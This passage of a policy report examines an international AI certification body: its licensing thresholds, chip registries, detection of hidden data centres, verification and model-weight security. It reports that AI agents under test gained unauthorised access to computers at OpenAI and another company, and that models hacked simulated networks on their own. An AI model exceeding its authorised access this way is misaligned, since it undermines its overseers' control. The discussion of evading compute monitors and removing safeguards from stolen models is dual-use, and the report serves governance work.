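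Trager and colleagues try to give them that chance without driving away the leading AI powers. The IAEA reserves board seats for the ten countries that its outgoing board judges most advanced in nuclear technology. The IAIO could likewise reserve seats for the countries most advanced in AI, along with seats for less advanced countries, technical experts and civil society. The leading powers might stay out if they had too little influence, but giving them too much would make the organisation look like a cartel.

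Whether the IAIO should belong to the UN is also undecided. The great powers share an interest in safe flights and in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, which makes ICAO and the IAEA easier to run. Their interests in AI differ more, and some might use the IAIO to learn about their rivals' companies. Trager and colleagues therefore also consider making it an independent non-profit or a public-private partnership. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers, a private non-profit that manages the internet's domain names, does its work well, but governments that want more influence over it often question its legitimacy.

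### Would the bans be legal?

WTO agreements let governments restrict trade to protect life and health, as long as they do not discriminate arbitrarily or use safety as an excuse for protectionism. The agreements also include exceptions for essential security interests. In an appendix, Trager and colleagues argue that the bans would fit these rules, partly because the WTO encourages governments to base technical restrictions on international standards, which the IAIO could provide.

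The bans might still have to pass a "necessity test". A WTO panel would consider how important the aim is, how much a ban contributes to it, how far it restricts trade, and whether a less restrictive alternative is reasonably available. Certifying companies seems to be such an alternative. A company in an uncertified country could show that its product is safe and ask why a certified country should refuse it. Exempting such companies would make the bans easier to defend, but it would also reduce the pressure on their governments. Trager and colleagues expect the bans to pass if they reduce risk effectively, although the outcome would depend on how the bans are designed.

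### Alternatives to certification

Most rival proposals are also based on an existing institution. Besides the IAEA, the usual models are the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research, and CERN, the European laboratory for particle physics. A group of allies could also form a club with its own standards.

| Model | What the AI version would do | Who would check compliance | What would happen to violators |
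|---|---|---|---|
| IAIO | Set minimum standards and certify countries | National regulators check companies; the IAIO checks countries | Certified countries restrict trade |
| IAEA | Inspect AI development directly | International inspectors | The UN Security Council decides |
| IPCC | Assess the evidence on AI and its risks | Nobody | Nothing |
| CERN | Pool research on AI or its safety | Nobody | Nothing |
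| Club of allies | Set standards for its members | The members | Members can restrict trade |

An IAEA for AI would give the world independent information about what companies are building. But under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, IAEA inspectors verify only the declarations of countries without nuclear weapons. An AI version would have to inspect the most powerful countries, and any permanent member of the Security Council could veto action against itself. Bodies like the IPCC and CERN are easier to accept because they don't police anyone, and their research could help the IAIO set its standards.

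A club of allies is the most realistic alternative, because its members can agree quickly and trust each other with sensitive information. But Ho and colleagues warn that a club may find it harder to enlist other countries later, and a club without China would leave out one of the leading AI powers. Trager and colleagues think both could coexist, with a global minimum standard and stricter rules among allies.

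According to Scholefield and colleagues, some scholars, including Emma Klein and Stewart Patrick, think great-power competition makes new treaties or institutions infeasible in the near future. These scholars would rather strengthen the existing patchwork of summits, standards bodies and UN initiatives.

### Models that anyone can download

Import bans work best on goods that pass through a port. Many developers publish their model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model, so anyone can download them and build a product with them. A customs officer cannot tell which model a product uses. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and that export controls would have to change to handle it.

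Downloads also weaken the threat to withhold models. Ho and colleagues observed in 2023 that models that had been at the frontier a year earlier were already widely available. An uncertified country could therefore use fairly recent AI without any certified country's permission, although it would still need chips to run it on a large scale.

Certification could still help if the standards required companies to test models before publishing their weights. Bans could also influence businesses that want to sell openly in certified markets and would risk a penalty for lying about their suppliers, but they would do little to stop a criminal who had downloaded a copy of a model.

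### What governments had done by December 2026

No government has adopted the scheme, but several have introduced parts of it. The EU comes closest to its import rules. Scholefield and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act keeps systems that break its rules out of the European market. But the Act sets standards for products rather than countries, so a company that meets them can sell in Europe however badly its own government regulates AI. This is fairer to the company but puts less pressure on its government.

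The US limits on chip sales to China resemble the export half of the proposal. Japan and the Netherlands had introduced similar controls by 2023, as Ho and colleagues note, so exporters can act together on AI hardware. But the controls target a rival and are not tied to a common safety standard that China could be certified as meeting.

Governments have also introduced some of the national regulation that an IAIO would audit. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026) lists Chinese rules on generative AI services, labels for AI-generated content, and AI agents, as well as a US initiative on agent standards. In December 2025, Britain's AI Security Institute published a report that drew on its evaluations of more than 30 frontier systems. An IAIO could use this work in its standards, but for now each country decides for itself whether its rules are good enough.

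The UN has set up a scientific panel on AI, somewhat like the IPCC for climate change. According to the World Internet Conference, the panel published a preliminary report in July 2026, and governments held the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. The panel and the dialogue give countries shared evidence and a place to talk, but neither certifies anyone or restricts trade. A separate network of government institutes has tested models jointly, which could help with the technical work on common standards.

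Also in July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to found the World AI Cooperation Organization, so sceptics were too pessimistic about whether governments could create a new institution at all. But the organisation's purposes, which include promoting beneficial, safe and fair AI, are much looser than certifying regulators, and its membership is still far from global.

The nearest thing to a trial audit was a non-governmental assessment by the World Internet Conference, which used public information to judge how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Its 22 indicators included laws, testing and compliance. One of the project's two leaders, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge, also co-wrote the 2023 proposal. The assessment carries no penalties and explicitly avoids ranking countries. Most countries did relatively well on institutions but worse on technical testing and on verifying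 compliance, and fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. If the IAIO had opened in 2026 with demanding standards, many of these countries would probably have failed.

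## How could compliance be checked, and why does company security matter?

A national regulator can enforce AI standards only if it knows who is training large models and where. Trager and colleagues suggest collecting this information through three kinds of licence, which the IAIO could require every certified country to introduce.

| Licence | Example threshold | What the holder must do |
|---|---|---|
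| Frontier model | More than 10²⁴ FLOP of training | Describe the training method, data and hardware to the regulator in advance; submit to a risk evaluation; protect the released model from copying and prohibited changes |
| AI company | Training above a set amount of compute | Show that its systems are secure; follow guidance on sharing models; document its past compliance |
| Data centre | More than 1,000 AI chips | Account for all chips bought from manufacturers; refuse unlicensed companies and projects; defend against cyberattacks; report customers who train frontier models or put them to high-risk uses |

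FLOP are floating-point operations, the calculations a computer performs, and 10²⁴ is a one followed by 24 zeros. Because data centres would have to report their customers, a company could not hide a large training run by failing to apply for a licence.

### Do the thresholds fit together?

Suppose a data centre has 1,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2023. Chips spend much of a training run waiting for data, so assume they manage 40% of that speed. Together they perform

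1,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 4 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

At that rate they reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days. A site with 999 chips could train a model at the licensing threshold in a month without a data-centre licence. The company would still need a licence for any model above the threshold, but the site's operator would not have to report it. Regulators would have to lower the limit to about 80 chips for the same training to take a full year at an unlicensed site.

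The 10²⁴ figure also covers far more models than it once did. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development, counted only two models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP in 2020, but over 40 released in 2023. It also counts models above 10²⁵ FLOP, and the number above 10²⁴ lies between the two counts. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, published by GovAI, forecasts that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028. All of those would need a licence under the 2023 example, as would every model between 10²⁴ and 10²⁵ FLOP.

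Epoch AI suggests that monitoring thresholds may have to rise as more models cross them. But better algorithms are a reason to lower them. If an improvement cuts the compute needed for a dangerous ability tenfold, a model that once took 10²⁴ FLOP takes 10²³, and 1,000 chips can train it in under three days. Trager and colleagues expect regulators to keep adjusting the threshold. Regulators could estimate how efficient training has become by comparing models' test scores with the compute used to train them, without learning how the algorithms work.

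*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four later proposals that would prohibit training above a fixed amount of compute. Their limits range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousandfold difference.

### Why regulators would count chips

Advanced AI needs algorithms, data and compute. Anyone can copy an algorithm or a dataset without removing the original, but only one data centre can use a given chip at a time. Chips are also physical objects that need electricity and cooling, and very few companies can make the best ones.

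Governments could count advanced chips at several points in the supply chain. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips. The Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures almost all of those chips, and only three firms make the high-bandwidth memory used with them.

A registry would give each chip a unique identity number at the factory. Its owner would report every sale, move and installation until the chip was destroyed. Regulators could compare manufacturers' sales records with data centres' declarations, and send inspectors to check the numbers on the chips. If a manufacturer had sold 5,000 chips to a company that declared only 4,000, the company would have to explain where the other 1,000 were. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) compares this to accounting for nuclear material and rates a registry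 as feasible in the near term. Meters that count the chips' operations from inside would be more informative, but much harder to build.

Trager and colleagues suggested that the IAIO could keep such a registry, but did not make it essential to certification. Governments could start with chips they already control. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) examines checks that the United States could introduce in about a year. These would test whether an exported chip is still where it should be, whether its user is legitimate, and whether the user is doing something prohibited with it. Avellar and Grunewald think the same methods could help monitor an international agreement.

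A registry works best for chips made after it begins. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but the large data centres it has identified hold only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that around a million chips might remain unaccounted for after further tracing, which would be enough for a thousand sites at the 2023 threshold.

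Powerful gaming chips are another gap. The best are nearly as capable as specialised AI chips, so governments would have to either track a consumer product or leave some AI work outside the system.

### Split training runs and hidden sites

A company could also divide a training run between several sites. Five data centres with 900 chips each would all be below the threshold, but together they could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in less than a week if they lost little speed sending data to each other. To address this, Trager and colleagues suggested that regulators consider how close together chips are and how fast the connections between them are, as well as the number at each site. Reports from data centres would also help reveal a customer who had spread its work among several providers, but neither measure helps if the sites are secret.

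Koopmanschap and Barten found that satellites can reliably detect an undisguised data centre with about 10,000 H100s, which draws around 10 megawatts. It needs large cooling equipment that looks out of place on such a small building. A data centre with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of air-cooled equipment as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre shipping container. Small data centres are also hard to identify from electricity records, because many ordinary businesses use as much power.

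The 1,000-chip threshold is therefore ten times lower than the size that satellites can reliably find. At the speed assumed earlier, a hidden site with 10,000 H100s could train a model with 10²⁵ FLOP, the level at which the EU's AI Act presumes "systemic risk", in 29 days. It would need about eight years to reach 10²⁷, roughly where Epoch AI projected the largest models would be by 2026. So satellites could make it hard to secretly match the leading companies, but a hidden site could still train a model that was advanced a few years earlier.

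A government that disguised its data centre would be harder to catch. Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden sites with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100s, although they think the largest would be hard to conceal. A site with 100,000 could reach 10²⁷ FLOP in under ten months. Their figure for satellites is based on a single public study, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. Whistleblowers could also help, though a small site has fewer employees who might talk.

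### Checking a computation without seeing it

Inspectors who know where every chip is still have to find out what it is doing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025) concluded that governments could not yet verify rules about the computations inside each other's data centres, but thought this would become possible after a few years of serious effort. They based this on deliberately pessimistic assumptions, including that companies can split training between distant sites with little loss of efficiency and that algorithms improve quickly.

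The main difficulty is that evidence of good behaviour may also be a secret. A US company could prove that it had followed the rules by giving Chinese inspectors its training data, code and model weights, but it would then have given away the model. Harack and colleagues propose a way around this:

1. Trusted equipment in the company's data centre makes a digital fingerprint of the code and data. The fingerprint reveals nothing about them, but any later change to them would produce a different one.
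2. The company sends the originals, encrypted, to a neutral data centre that both governments have helped to build and secure.
3. Computers there confirm that the originals match the fingerprint, then test whether the training followed the rules.
4. The inspectors receive the result of the test and nothing else.

Some leading chips already have security features that could produce the fingerprints. Adding new features would take years, and a government would struggle to prove they had no hidden purpose, because nobody can examine the full structure of an advanced chip without destroying it. Harack and colleagues therefore also consider separate devices that record the traffic between chips. These could use older, simpler technology that both sides could inspect, and engineers might build and install them within months.

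*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) develops this second approach. The method provides evidence of what declared chips have done, but does not address undeclared ones. Koopmanschap and Barten find that eight treaty proposals also give more attention to monitoring known data centres than to finding hidden ones. Better monitoring of known sites could make hidden ones more attractive to a government that intended to cheat.

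Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about verifying AI in weapons, because the devices move around and armed forces will not let rivals examine them closely. This supports Trager's earlier decision to begin with civilian AI. It also means a verified civilian agreement might leave governments suspicious of each other's military programmes.

### A stolen model needs no licence

Licences can control who trains a model, but not who uses a stolen copy. A thief gets an expensively trained model without buying the chips, and can then use it in a country outside the IAIO system. Developers who publish their models' weights create the same problem, since nobody needs to steal a copy.

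A simple calculation shows how little compute the thief would need to run the model. By a common rule of thumb, training requires six operations for each parameter (a single weight) and each token (a word or part of a word) in the training data. Producing a token afterwards requires only two operations per parameter. A model with 70 billion parameters, trained on 2.4 trillion tokens, therefore takes about 10²⁴ FLOP to train:

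6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (2.4 × 10¹²) ≈ 10²⁴.

A 1,000-token answer takes about 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP, and the model could produce seven billion such answers before using as much compute as its training did. Its weights would take up about 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A handful of chips could run the model, so no limit on the size of data centres would catch someone who stole it.

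Trager and colleagues therefore made security a condition of the licences for both companies and data centres. They already believed that determined governments, and perhaps others, could steal AI systems. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) suggests that the United States might not need an international agreement if strong export controls and very strong protection of model weights preserved its lead. But this strategy would not protect anyone from American mistakes, and one successful theft could undo it.

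### How secure are AI companies?

The best-known framework for answering this question comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study from the research organisation RAND by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues. According to a summary of the same title by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the study, it identifies 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and estimates how feasible each would be for different attackers, from opportunistic criminals to well-resourced governments. From this, the study defines five security levels and recommends preliminary benchmarks for them.

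| Security level | Attackers that the company should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Cybercrime syndicates and malicious insiders |
| 4 | Leading state hacking agencies in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, when the theft is a top priority |

The levels are useful because a company can be secure against criminals and still be an easy target for a foreign intelligence agency. The speaker in *Security*, a talk hosted by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, says that the companies' current levels are not public. The speaker adds that some weights are still stored on researchers' own machines and laptops, but that companies will probably confine them increasingly to data centres. If that is right, some companies have not yet taken a fairly basic precaution.

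OpenAI told VentureBeat in 2023 that it gave outsiders access to its most capable models through an online interface so that the weights and source code "remain controlled". This prevents customers from downloading a model, but a hacker or a dishonest employee could still steal it.

The companies' more recent safety figures can also mislead. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of prohibited cyber requests in tests that tried to trick it into helping, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement in preventing misuse by customers, but the figure doesn't measure how hard the weights are to steal. A thief could retrain a stolen copy to stop refusing, and OpenAI could not stop them by monitoring or closing an account.

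Some AI models are now capable hackers. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes an attack on a simulated company network with strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models broke in without human help in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. A model first completed the institute's simulation of a small, weakly defended network only in April. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. The fastest took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50 in compute.

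The test was easier than a real attack in some ways, because no security team was watching the network and a setup error gave the model a head start. Its success does not prove that it could steal weights from an AI company, which would have people and software looking for intruders. The testers had also turned off the models' cyber safeguards, so an ordinary customer should find the public version less helpful. But a thief with a copy of the weights could remove many of those safeguards too, so testing without them is a fairly realistic way to judge the danger of theft.

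The results also make RAND's levels harder to apply. The study sorted attackers partly by their skill and resources, but a criminal group with a stolen copy of a model like Astra might be able to do what previously only a government could. One successful theft could then make the next one easier. Defenders can use the same models, so who has the advantage depends partly on whether defenders get access first.

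Insiders may include the models themselves. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing gained unauthorised access to computers at another company and at OpenAI. OpenAI later reported in an overview that GPT-6 Astra was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within security boundaries and its authorised tasks. OpenAI ran those evaluations itself, and regulators would want outsiders to repeat them before granting a licence.

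Better protection for weights would still leave other secrets exposed. A later study by RAND applies a similar five-level framework to the techniques behind AI progress. These techniques are much harder to contain than weights because they are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's memories. An engineer who changes jobs could take a valuable method to a rival without copying any files, and the rival could use it to train a comparable model with fewer chips.

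### Keeping secrets from the inspectors

Inspection creates its own security risk. Some safety tests require only asking a model questions, but others require access to its internal workings or to details of how its developers trained it. An inspector could sell what they learned, and a hacker could steal the inspector's records. Trager and colleagues note that some governments are believed to have used the IAEA to discover nuclear secrets.

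They therefore see national regulators as a "firewall" that protects companies' secrets. Each government inspects its own companies, so international staff would rarely need to see a leading company's code. But a government that wanted its national champion to win could tell its regulator to overlook a violation, and the IAIO would have less evidence to detect it because of the firewall.

Standards can also reveal secrets. Suppose an American company finds a way to train models with a tenth of the compute. The IAIO ought to lower its licensing threshold, but the US government would have to explain why, and the explanation might help rivals make the same discovery. Trager and colleagues think many standards would avoid this problem. For example, testing whether a model gives instructions for terrorism may require little knowledge of how its developers built it.

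For harder cases, the 2023 proposal uses the IAEA's handling of intelligence as a model. After the 1991 Gulf War exposed secret nuclear sites in Iraq, the agency began to consider information from national intelligence services but kept its own ability to check it. Staff signed non-disclosure agreements, only a few people could see the material, and the agency punished leaks. Governments could also brief the director general privately. Allison Carnegie, a co-author of the proposal, and Austin Carson have argued that these protections led governments to share more.

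An IAIO could adopt the same rules, or let a government recommend a standard without giving the technical reasons. Other governments would then have to trust the recommendation, which would be hard when a stricter standard might also hold back their own companies. Trager and colleagues accept that leading countries will sometimes refuse to share information even when the public would benefit.

The neutral data centre that Harack and colleagues later proposed could reduce the need for trust by letting a company prove that it had done some things without revealing how. It would also be an extremely valuable target, because it would handle the secrets of several countries' leading companies at once.

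Stricter agreements would make the problem worse. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) considers rules against developing new AI methods. Such rules could slow the algorithmic progress that keeps undermining compute thresholds. To enforce them, inspectors might have to review all the code for training runs on monitored computers, which is the material that companies and governments most want to hide.
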